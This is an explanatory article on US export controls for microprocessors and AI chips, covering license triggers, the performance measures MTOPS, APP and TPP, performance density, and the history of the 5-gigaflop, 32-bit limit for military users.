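# How US Export Rules Limit Microprocessors by Processing Speed and Arithmetic Width

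## What the export rules cover and when a license is needed

The United States restricts the sale abroad of computer processors that could strengthen a rival's armed forces. Many of the restrictions are numerical limits on how fast a chip calculates and the width of the numbers it works on. One long-standing rule bars selling military users in certain countries any processor that performs at least 5 billion calculations a second and has an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. Since October 2022, the government has added much higher limits, and revised them several times, to control which artificial intelligence chips may go to China and a changing list of other countries.

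Both limits belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Weapons proper mostly come under separate State Department rules. The legal basis for the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act, signed on August 13, 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act lets the agency keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and regulate what happens to them after they leave the country. The act also lets BIS skip the public notice and comment period that most federal rules go through. This is a large part of why the limits can change so fast. The January 2026 rule, for example, took effect the day it was published.

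### What the rules reach

The EAR apply to more than goods leaving American ports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to everything physically in the United States, to every item of US origin wherever it is now, and to some foreign-made goods. A foreign product can come under the rules because of the American parts inside it. Suppose a Korean firm builds a $1,000 circuit board with $200 worth of controlled US chips on it, so that the US share is 20%. For most destinations the cut-off is 25%, and the board is outside the EAR. For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria the cut-off is 10%, and the same board is inside. (BIS allows no such margin for some sensitive items.)

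A foreign product can also come under the EAR because its maker used certain American technology or software, even if the product contains no American parts. This "foreign direct product" rule matters a great deal for AI chips because foreign factories make so many of them. A foreign-made AI chip that the rule covers remains covered after a foreign firm builds it into a server, as National Law Review noted in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

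An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under BIS's jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a license. Many such items are not on the control list, and BIS gives them the catch-all label EAR99.

The rules cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export". Goods that only pass through a country are treated as an export to their final destination. A reexport, under the Bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, even if the goods don't move. Under the newest AI chip controls, a data center that already owns its chips can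 need a license because it starts renting them to different customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Bit length, FLOPS and the three list entries

The limit that applies to a microprocessor depends on what the chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a microprocessor by its arithmetic logic unit, the part that adds, subtracts and compares numbers. The unit's bit length is how many binary digits (ones and zeros) it handles in one operation. Eight binary digits can represent 256 different values, 16 can represent 65,536, and 32 can represent about 4.3 billion. A narrow unit can still work with large numbers, but it needs more steps. A 32-bit unit adds two 32-bit numbers in one step, while an 8-bit unit adds them in four pieces and carries from each to the next, much as people add long numbers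 column by column on paper.

FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number can have a fractional part, and a computer stores it roughly the way scientists write very large or small quantities, as some digits plus an exponent that sets the position of the point. Each addition or multiplication of such numbers counts as one operation, and a gigaflops is a billion operations a second. A processor that completes two operations per clock tick, at 2.5 billion ticks a second, therefore rates 5 gigaflops, exactly the old limit. This rating is a peak, and real programs usually run well below it because the processor spends part of its time waiting for data.

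Chip speeds are hard to compare without knowing the width of the numbers being processed. The same area of silicon can multiply narrow numbers much faster than wide ones, and AI models tolerate narrow numbers well, so an AI chip's count of 8-bit operations can look much higher than another chip's count of 64-bit operations. For AI chips, BIS corrects for this by multiplying the rate by the bit length, which gives a figure called total processing performance (TPP).

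BIS classifies controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A marks physical goods rather than software or technology. BIS created two of the three codes that matter here, 3A090 and 4A090, on October 7, 2022, in the rule that Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) describes.

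| ECCN | What it covers | What usually triggers a license requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3A991 | Ordinary processors and various other electronic parts | The buyer or the use; the destination alone only for a few heavily sanctioned countries |
| 3A090 | AI chips above set performance levels, and certain high-bandwidth memory | The destination alone for dozens of countries; elsewhere, the buyer or the use |
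| 4A090 | Computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips | As for 3A090 |

### Three ways to need a license

In the simplest case, whether an export needs a license depends on the item and its destination. The exporter finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), then checks whether that code requires a license for that country. What the exporter believes about the buyer is irrelevant at this stage. If a license is required, the exporter needs one whether the buyer is a children's hospital or an air force.

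BIS sets rules for destinations largely through Country Groups, listed in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group D:1 contains countries of national security concern. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo and follows the State Department's list, which prevails if the two differ. Many countries are in both groups, including China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. Others, such as Kazakhstan, are only in D:1. Here China includes Hong Kong but not Macau, which is why the AI chip rules often refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

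The list of destinations that require a license for AI chips changed again on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, the requirement covers country groups D:1, D:4 (countries of missile concern) and D:5, except for some close partners, as well as the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Some shipments are exempt. For example, a shipment to a US-headquartered company in Malaysia needs no license under the new country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports.

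An item can also require a license because of who will use it or what they will use it for, even when the item and the country alone would not require one. For example, the 5-gigaflop limit in the eCFR's *§ 744.17 Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors* applies only when the processor is for a military use or a military user in a D:1 country. Similarly, the November 2026 control on data centers applies anywhere in the world once a data center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country.

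Controls of this second kind depend on what the exporter knows. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. As Export Law Blog pointed out in writing about a BIS case against the company Amplifier Research, the definition does not settle when a company knows something, or whether each employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

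For data centers, BIS tells exporters what they must find out, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls the center's customers. Lawyers differ slightly on what happens if a data center doesn't answer. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), reads the rule to mean that BIS will presume knowledge if the center cannot or will not answer. A&O Shearman and National Law Review call the refusal a "red flag", a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. The second reading leaves more room to settle the matter with other evidence, but an exporter with no answers would be unwise to ship under either.

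The third way is a notice from BIS, which can inform a particular company that it needs a license for certain items or customers because the risk of diversion is too high. Under the 5-gigaflop rule, a senior Commerce official must give or direct the notice, and if it is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days. BIS can send similar notices about data centers. A notice lets BIS act against one buyer without rewriting a regulation. A company that has received no notice must still work out whether the general rule applies.

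### How BIS decides

A license exception is a standing permission to ship, under certain conditions, something that would otherwise need a license, so the exporter doesn't have to apply for one. If no license requirement applies, the exporter enters "NLR", for "no license required", on the export filing. The 5-gigaflop rule removes both options for the sales it covers, except for certain shipments for the US government or cooperating governments.

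Otherwise the exporter applies for a license, and the outcome depends heavily on BIS's preset review policy. The policy may be a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve; case-by-case review, under which it weighs each application on its facts; or a presumption of approval. Two countries can therefore face the same license requirement but have very different prospects of getting the chips.

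The review policy affects whether companies apply for a license at all. In January 2026, BIS moved some AI chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter certifies that certain conditions are met. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default. A count of denials would therefore understate how many sales a presumption of denial prevents, because many would-be sellers never apply.

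The January change treats exports and reexports differently. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a dealer in a third country wants to send an H200 to a Chinese customer, that is a reexport, and the presumption of denial still applies.

The licensing policy for a country group can differ from rule to rule. Kazakhstan is in D:1, so an application to sell an ordinary processor to its army faces a presumption of denial. But under the November 2026 rule, an application to sell a far more powerful AI chip to a civilian Kazakh company faces a presumption of approval. The old limit concerns military buyers, while the AI chip rules treat most D:1 countries outside D:5 as acceptable customers that BIS wants to check.

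### One sale, step by step

Under *Steps for Using the EAR* in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), exporters first check whether the regulations cover an item, then whether any prohibition applies, and then whether there is an exception. Suppose a distributor in Ohio receives an order for 200 server processors from a maker of factory control equipment in Chengdu, China. Each processor has a 64-bit arithmetic unit and a peak speed of 400 gigaflops.

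The chips are in Ohio, so they are subject to the EAR even if a factory in Taiwan made them. They are ordinary processors, well below the AI chip thresholds, and the distributor classifies them as 3A991. The destination is China, even if the freight company routes the boxes through Singapore. The classification and destination alone do not make a license necessary. If the distributor checked nothing else, it would enter NLR and ship the chips.

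The distributor still has to consider who the buyer is. The buyer's website names a naval research institute among its customers and advertises a signal-processing board for ship radar. Under the 5-gigaflop rule, a military user includes any company whose work is intended to support military uses, and this buyer looks very much like one. China is in D:1, and the chips are above both 5 gigaflops and 32 bits, so the distributor needs a license and should expect a refusal. It would need one even if the buyer promised to use these chips in factory equipment, because the rule covers sales to a military user as well as sales for a military use. The distributor also could not escape the requirement by avoiding the buyer's website.

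Suppose the Chengdu buyer's business is entirely civilian. The distributor checks, finds nothing, has had no notice from BIS, and ships lawfully. A year later, the buyer resells 50 of the processors to a missile workshop in the same city. Because this is an in-country transfer for a military use, the buyer needed a license from BIS before making it, though BIS may never learn of the sale.

If the order had been for AI chips under 3A090, the distributor would have needed a license simply because the destination was China, however harmless the buyer. Its chances of getting one would have depended on whether the chip was below the January 2026 performance limits and whether the distributor could certify the conditions attached to them.

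## How the rules measure processing speed and arithmetic width

The Ohio distributor's 400-gigaflop server processor was 80 times over the old limit but far below the new AI chip limits. BIS states the two sets of limits in different units, so comparing them takes some care. The old limit is a number of operations per second with a separate minimum arithmetic width, while the AI chip limits include width in the speed figure. Before setting either, BIS rated processors in a third unit, MTOPS, and it still rates whole computers in a fourth.

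The rules all have to account for chips being faster on narrow numbers than on wide ones. Circuits that multiply one pair of 64-bit numbers per clock tick can often multiply two pairs of 32-bit numbers or four pairs of 16-bit numbers instead, so a maker could truthfully advertise any of the three rates.

### MTOPS

For more than a decade until 2006, the US government rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An old edition of the control list's computer chapter, *Category 4*, gives the calculation in three steps.

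The first step is to find the rate, R, of each computing element, usually an arithmetic unit. For floating-point work, R is the higher of the unit's addition and multiplication rates. For whole numbers, R is a third of the addition rate.

The second step adjusts for width:

theoretical performance = R × L, where L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

Word length is the width of the numbers in bits. L is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits. The exporter repeats the calculation for every width the unit supports and uses the highest result.

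The third step combines the units. The fastest unit counts in full, and every other unit that shares memory with it counts at 75%. Units that don't share memory count for less if they are connected by slow links or if there are very many of them, and each one after the 256th counts at 30% or less.

Suppose a processor runs at 1 GHz (a billion cycles a second) and completes one 64-bit floating-point addition and one multiplication per cycle. The rules treat the adder and the multiplier as separate elements. Each has an R of 1,000 million operations a second and an L of 1, so the chip rates 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,750 MTOPS. If the designer lets the same circuits handle two 32-bit additions and two 32-bit multiplications per cycle, each element's R doubles to 2,000 and its L falls to 2/3. The chip then rates 1,333 + 0.75 × 1,333, or about 2,333 MTOPS, which is a third higher even though it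 does no more 64-bit work than before.

### The 2006 change of formula

This had become a problem by the mid-2000s because cheap mass-market processors had gained special instructions for short numbers, mainly to handle sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) concluded that counting those operations overstated the machines' capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also complained that MTOPS was hard to calculate and gave ordinary computers ratings similar to those of vector supercomputers, which are special-order machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The government cared much more about the vector machines because they were better at the calculations that matter for national security.

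The replacement was adjusted peak performance (APP). The 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed on it in December 2005, and it entered the EAR on April 24, 2006. For each processor in a computer, the exporter counts the floating-point additions and multiplications it can complete per tick, using only numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies by the clock rate. This gives a peak rate, R. Then:

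APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations a second. BIS described the 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared across a range of programs. To qualify as a vector processor, a chip needs, among other things, at least eight registers (small, fast stores inside the processor) that each hold 64 numbers or more. An ordinary desktop processor has short vector instructions but falls far short of this requirement, so it gets the lower weight.

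APP counts operations on 64-bit numbers in full and excludes operations on narrower ones. That suited the supercomputers of 2006, but a chip designed only for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is, so APP would have been useless for controlling many AI accelerators.

BIS had considered other approaches, such as counting the processors in a computer instead of using a formula, or including the speed of the memory or of the links between processors. It said all of them raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS did.

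BIS converted some of the old limits into the new unit by finding a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the old limit, calculating its APP, and rounding up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. The main limit for computers went from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT, a level the government chose after a wider assessment of what it needed to protect. The new limit was looser, and BIS expected it to cut license applications for high-performance computers by about 90%, which meant six fewer applications over six months.

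License applications for computers in Category 4 of the control list must still state APP, according to the text of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked on August 26, 2026. But in the 2006 change, BIS kept MTOPS for the limit on individual microprocessors in ECCN 3A991 and moved the formula into the electronics chapter so that exporters could still find it. The microprocessor limit later changed to gigaflops.

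### What 5 gigaflops means in practice

That entry now applies two tests, 5 gigaflops and 32 bits, and covers only chips that meet both. The second test uses the term "access width", which is odd for an arithmetic unit but most naturally means its bit length. The entry doesn't cover a 16-bit processor, however fast it runs, and going from 32 bits to 64 makes no difference.

The entry has no formula for the 5 gigaflops. In the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reprinted when it revised the AI chip controls, 3A991 has a technical note on how to calculate the energy density of a battery cell, but none on how to calculate a processor's gigaflops. This leaves three things open: the width of the floating-point numbers, whether the speed is that of one core or the whole chip, and whether a combined multiply-and-add counts as one operation or two. (A core is a more or less complete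 processor within the chip, and most chips now have several.)

The sensible approach is to borrow the conventions of the other measures. Both APP and the AI chip formula use the theoretical peak, and both count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. For the whole chip, this gives:

GFLOPS = cores × clock rate in GHz × floating-point operations per core per tick

An ordinary eight-core desktop processor might run at 3 GHz, with two arithmetic units in each core that each perform four 64-bit multiply-adds at once. If each multiply-add counts as two operations, each core performs 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 operations per clock cycle, and the chip reaches 8 × 3 × 16 = 384 gigaflops, about 77 times the limit. With 32-bit numbers, the same chip would reach 768 gigaflops. Even a single core, with each multiply-add counted as one operation, would reach 24 gigaflops, which is still over the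 limit.

The missing formula therefore doesn't matter for anything sold as a PC or server processor today, but it can matter for the small processors in routers, cars and factory equipment. For example, a four-core chip at 1 GHz that completes one 32-bit multiply-add per core per clock cycle rates 8 gigaflops if each multiply-add counts as two operations and the cores are added together, as above. That puts it over the limit. It would be under the limit if a multiply-add counted as one operation, which gives 4 gigaflops, or if each core were rated separately, which gives 2. An exporter would be wise to use 8. A simple 32-bit controller with one core at 200 MHz rates 0.4 gigaflops and is under the limit by any of these methods.

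The limit was already low by the standards of 2006. When BIS set the APP limits that year, it used a manufacturer's projection that a 4 GHz dual-core Itanium, an Intel server chip, would have an APP of 0.0384 WT, or 128 gigaflops after dividing by the 0.3 weight. That projection looks high, since it requires 16 operations per core per clock cycle and the Itaniums of the time performed four. At four operations per core, the chip would still reach 32 gigaflops.

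Exporters rarely have to calculate these figures themselves. Intel, for example, publishes lists of its processors with gigaflops and APP figures for export compliance. Graphics chips usually come with a peak figure too. tzakharko explains in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* that makers typically advertise the highest rate the chip could theoretically reach with 32-bit multiply-adds. One of Apple's graphics cores has 128 units for 32-bit arithmetic. At a clock rate of just 1 GHz, with one multiply-add per unit per tick, the core would peak at 256 gigaflops.

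### Total processing performance

For AI chips, BIS did write down a method. Its first attempt, in October 2022, multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by their bit length. Companies replied that there were several ways to calculate TOPS, and BIS agreed that its notes were not clear enough for everyone to get the same answer. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the figure with total processing performance (TPP):

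TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). AI models consist largely of this operation, because each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results.

The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The TOPS or FLOPS figure on a data sheet normally includes this doubling already, so TPP can be calculated by multiplying that figure by the bit length, without doubling it again.

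The bit length is the width of the widest input to the multiplication. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, and the rules count these as 16-bit operations. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input also counts as a 16-bit operation.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Starting from the multiply-accumulate rate gives the same answer: 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

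If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter calculates the TPP of each and adds the results. One hundred identical units with a TPP of 48 each make a chip with a TPP of 4,800, which is the main threshold for AI chips.

BIS requires TPP to be calculated from a chip's "dense" rate, at which the chip performs every multiplication, including those by zero. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, which doubles their effective speed if a model's weights contain enough zeros in the right pattern. Makers often advertise this doubled, or "sparse", rate in their data sheets. For the H100 it is about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which would incorrectly give a TPP of 31,664.

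Most AI chips work at several widths, and BIS uses the highest TPP when it differs between them. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) found that most accelerators perform best at inference, the running of a finished model, with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The H100 has the same TPP at both widths because it is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia's newer B300 has a higher TPP at 4 bits than at 8. Nvidia rates it at about 4,500 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 36,000, and about 13,500 trillion at 4 bits, which gives the 54,000 that BIS uses.

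The table below lists the TPP figures for AI chips that National Law Review (2026) compiled for the November 2026 rule, and the speed each figure implies at the width shown. The last two rows show the desktop processor from the earlier example and the old limit on the same scale.

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
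| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 8 | 20,919 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |
| Eight-core desktop processor | 0.384 | 64 | 24.6 |
| A chip exactly at the 5-gigaflop, 32-bit limit | 0.005 | 32 | 0.16 |

The main AI chip threshold of 4,800 is therefore 30,000 times the old limit for military users. A desktop processor falls well above the old limit and well below the AI chip threshold.

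TPP depends heavily on what manufacturers publish. BIS bases it on a chip's theoretical maximum rate, which it assumes is the highest rate the maker claims in a manual or brochure. That assumption was safe while makers had every reason to claim high rates, but a maker whose sales to China depend on staying below a threshold has a reason to understate them. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, addresses this by requiring an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and verify their specifications before export.

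### Why BIS multiplies by the bit length

If a rule set a limit of 300 trillion operations a second without specifying a width, chip makers could choose which speed to report. The maker of a chip that performs 250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 500 trillion at 8 bits could quote the 16-bit speed and say that the chip is under the limit. If BIS limited only 8-bit speed, another maker could design a chip with no 8-bit mode. That chip would have no 8-bit speed to report but could still train AI models well at 16 bits.

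Multiplying by the bit length removes most of the advantage. The chip in the example has a TPP of 250 × 16 = 4,000 at 16 bits and 500 × 8 = 4,000 at 8 bits. In a similar example from BIS, 300 trillion operations at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both equal its threshold of 4,800. The figures match because halving the width typically doubles the speed. A chip that moves a fixed number of bits into its arithmetic units per tick can feed them twice as many numbers if each is half as wide.

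The next table shows the ratings of a chip whose speed exactly doubles each time the width is halved. All the arithmetic is floating-point, and the chip's rating at 64 bits is set to 1 under all three formulas.

| Width in bits | Relative speed | MTOPS rating | APP rating | TPP rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.33 | Not counted | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | Not counted | 1 |
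| 8 | 8 | 3.33 | Not counted | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | Not counted | 1 |

MTOPS adjusted for width, but too weakly. The one-third in its formula did not shrink with width, so a 4-bit operation counted more than a third as much as a 64-bit one, compared with a sixteenth under TPP.

Real chips don't follow the doubling rule exactly. A multiplier for numbers half as wide needs roughly a quarter of the circuitry, so a designer who cares mostly about narrow numbers can more than double the speed by halving the width, as Nvidia did at 4 bits with the B300. BIS therefore also needs the rule about taking the highest value, because otherwise Nvidia could report the B300 at 8 bits and lower its TPP by a third. A maker can still lower a chip's TPP by removing hardware support for the width that gives the highest value, but the buyer then loses that speed.

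BIS does not always account for bit length when it measures performance. Another part of 3A991, paragraph p, covers miscellaneous chips with a performance of 8 TOPS or more, but its definition of TOPS leaves out bit length. A chip that performs 5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 10 trillion at 8 bits meets the threshold only if the 8-bit speed is used. The definition calls for the theoretical peak, which suggests using the 8-bit speed. The ambiguity has little practical effect, since a 3A991 classification rarely makes a license necessary by itself.

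### Performance density

A limit on the TPP of each chip has an obvious weakness. A buyer who can't get one powerful chip can order several weaker ones and connect them. In the 2023 rule, BIS responded with a second figure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one package may contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies, which do the calculating, and only those made with "non-planar" transistors. In these transistors, the part that carries the current stands up from the surface of the silicon, so the gate that switches it on and off can surround it on several sides. All of the most advanced chips use them, while older manufacturing processes produce flat transistors. The area of a logic die with flat transistors doesn't count, and neither does the area of the separate memory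 stacks that sit beside the processor in an AI chip.

The H100 has a single logic die of about 814 square millimeters. Its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

Splitting a chip into smaller ones doesn't change its density. Suppose a design has a TPP of 6,400 on 800 square millimeters of silicon, for a density of 8. If the maker divides it into four equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 square millimeters, so its density is still 8. Each chip is far below the 4,800 TPP threshold, but BIS puts a chip in its top category if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. All four are therefore in that category.

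To lower the density, a maker has to use more silicon for the same performance. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 270 square millimeters has a density of 5.93, just over the 5.92 threshold. One more square millimeter lowers the density to 5.90 and moves the chip into a lower category, which BIS also controls but at first treated more leniently. The extra silicon doesn't have to do anything useful, but it adds to the cost because fewer large dies fit on each wafer and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A chip far above the threshold, such as one as fast as the H100, would need more than 2,670 square millimeters to get below 5.92, over three times the H100's actual area.

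Performance density is undefined for a chip made entirely with flat transistors, because the formula divides by the applicable die area, which is zero for such a chip. The 2023 technical note doesn't cover this case. The 4,800 limit still applies, but it would be hard to reach that speed with such an old process.

Density is measured one chip at a time, so limiting it can't stop a buyer from collecting many chips that are each below every limit. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies the November 2026 rule's data center control to aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. For example, 100 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 1,583,200. Unlike MTOPS, aggregate TPP includes no discount for slow connections between chips.

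## The 5-gigaflop, 32-bit limit and military users

The 5-gigaflop limit originally applied to civilian as well as military buyers. In the 1990s, any sufficiently fast processor needed a license for export to China. Between 1999 and 2003, the US government removed this general control in steps because ordinary PCs kept exceeding its speed limits. It kept only the controls on military users and a ban on sales to a few heavily sanctioned countries.

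### How the limits rose between 1998 and 2002

ECCN 3A001 set the speed at which a processor began to need a license for national security reasons. License Exception CIV let exporters ship somewhat faster chips to Country Group D:1 without applying for a license, provided that both the buyer and the use were civilian. Raising the 3A001 threshold therefore removed the license requirement on some chips for all buyers, including armies, while raising the CIV limit did so only for civilians.

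At the end of 1998, the threshold was 260 MTOPS and License Exception CIV covered chips up to 500 MTOPS. A chip that completes two 32-bit additions and two 32-bit multiplications per clock tick rates about 2,333 MTOPS per gigahertz, so it would reach the threshold at 111 MHz and the exception's limit at 214 MHz. New desktop PCs already ran faster than 214 MHz. The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in April 2002, raised the exception's limit to 1,200 MTOPS in *Expansion of License Exception CIV Eligibility for "Microprocessors" Controlled by ECCN 3A001* (1998). It issued more rules with similar titles in July 1999, November 1999 and June 2000.

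| In force from | Which figure changed | License threshold (MTOPS) | Civil-use exception, up to (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | | 260 | 500 |
| January 1, 1999 | Exception | 260 | 1,200 |
| July 1999 | Exception | 260 | 1,900 |
| November 26, 1999 | Exception | 260 | 3,500 |
| June 13, 2000 | Exception | 260 | 4,500 |
| July 12, 2000 | Threshold | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| April 9, 2001 | Both | 6,500 | None |
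| March 21, 2002 | Exception | 6,500 | 12,000 |

The United States raised the exception first because it could do so alone. The threshold followed the Wassenaar Arrangement's shared control list, so it stayed at 260 until the member countries agreed on a new figure. In *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration then raised the threshold to 3,500 in a single step.

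Officials did not always distinguish the two figures in public. In *Revised Microprocessor Export Rules Announced by Commerce Department* (2000), the Department of Commerce described the June 2000 change as a move from a "control level" of 3,500 MTOPS to one of 4,500. The change raised the exception but left the threshold at 260, and nothing changed that day for a Chinese military buyer. The rules for that buyer changed a month later, when the national security control stopped covering chips below 3,500 MTOPS.

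Roger Majak, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, defended the increases by arguing that processors were portable, sold in mass-market quantities and present in almost every PC. His bureau already expected to raise the exception again, to between 5,500 and 7,000 MTOPS, because manufacturers were about to release much faster chips.

In April 2001, the threshold rose to 6,500 MTOPS, above the ceiling of the civil-use exception. The Bureau of Export Administration abolished the exception, explaining in *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2001) that it saw no case for one above the new threshold. On January 2, 2002, President Bush announced that the exception would return with a ceiling of 12,000 MTOPS, and the rule appeared in the Federal Register that March. The restored exception covered every D:1 country except North Korea.

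The exception's limit had risen 24-fold in a little over three years. Processors had not become 24 times faster in that time, so some of the increase was the limit catching up with existing chips. Even so, the government was writing a new rule every few months for chips sold in ordinary computer shops.

### Why BIS freed ordinary processors in 2003

Wassenaar's members agreed in February 2002 to stop controlling general-purpose processors by speed. BIS put the change into US law on January 14, 2003, in *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003). Its reasons mostly concerned its own workload. Manufacturers made these chips in very large volumes for PCs, cell phones and wireless base stations, and sold them through many channels. The chips improved so quickly that BIS had to keep adjusting the limits to avoid spending its limited staff time on mass-market goods.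 But BIS also noted that the same processors were useful in a wide variety of weapons, and it was unwilling to let armies obtain them without restriction.

BIS therefore split the old control in two. It moved the speed test from 3A001 to a new entry, 3A991.a.1, and kept the figures at 6,500 MTOPS and 32 bits. Based on destination, a chip in the new entry needed a license only for countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism, which in 2003 were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. For other destinations, BIS wrote section 744.17, which required a license only for military uses and military users in D:1 countries.

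A civilian company in Shanghai, which could previously buy chips of up to 12,000 MTOPS without a license, now had no upper limit. The limit for Chinese military buyers stayed at 6,500 MTOPS. Previously, the exporter of a chip above that limit had to apply for a license unless it could show that the civil-use exception applied. Now it could ship the chip without a license unless it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer or the use was military. The change removed most of the paperwork but made exporters responsible for knowing their customers.

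BIS continued to control chips under 3A001 if they were hardened against radiation, rated to work above 125°C or below −55°C (with an exemption for civilian cars and trains), or equipped with very fast links for joining several processors together. Few office computers need any of these features, which remained good signs of a military chip after speed had stopped being one.

### How 6,500 MTOPS became 5 gigaflops

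BIS changed the unit on November 5, 2007, in *December 2006 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2007), which removed the last references to MTOPS from the EAR. In 3A991.a.1, BIS replaced "6,500 million theoretical operations per second" with "5 GFLOPS" and kept the 32-bit condition. It said it made the change to keep the entry consistent with its rules on processor technology, but it did not explain why it chose 5 GFLOPS.

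The figure very probably comes from a conversion that BIS had made the year before. When it changed the unit for whole computers, BIS's 2006 computer rule converted a 6,500-MTOPS limit on certain computers for Sudan into 0.0015 weighted teraflops. An ordinary processor has a weight of 0.3 in that unit, so the unweighted speed is:

0.0015 ÷ 0.3 = 0.005 teraflops = 5 gigaflops

A calculation from the MTOPS formula gives nearly the same answer. The chip rated at 2,333 MTOPS per gigahertz reaches 6,500 MTOPS at about 2.8 GHz. If it completes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per clock cycle, it runs at about 5.6 gigaflops at that speed.

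The limit has hardly changed since April 2001. The government changed one or both of the limit's figures seven times between January 1999 and March 2002, when the limits interfered with ordinary trade. Once the limit applied only to military users, the companies that had pressed for increases had little reason to care about its level.

### Section 744.17 element by element

The rule covers a processor only if it meets both limits, 5 gigaflops and 32 bits, but the sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations that sets them is badly worded. It lists microprocessors, microcomputers and microcontrollers and gives the limits only after the last, so a very literal reader could apply them to microcontrollers alone. The rule would then cover every microprocessor, however slow. BIS can't have meant that, because its own cross-references on the control list describe "microprocessors having a processing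 speed of 5 GFLOPS or more".

The exporter needs a license if, at the time of shipment, it knows or has reason to know that the chip is for a military use or user, or if BIS has told it so. An exporter that learns this only after shipping has not broken the rule, but it would break it by shipping again without a license.

The rule applies only if the military use or the military user is in a D:1 country. A sale to a dealer in Singapore needs a license if the exporter knows the dealer is buying for an arms factory in China. The rule does not cover a sale to a French missile maker for French missiles.

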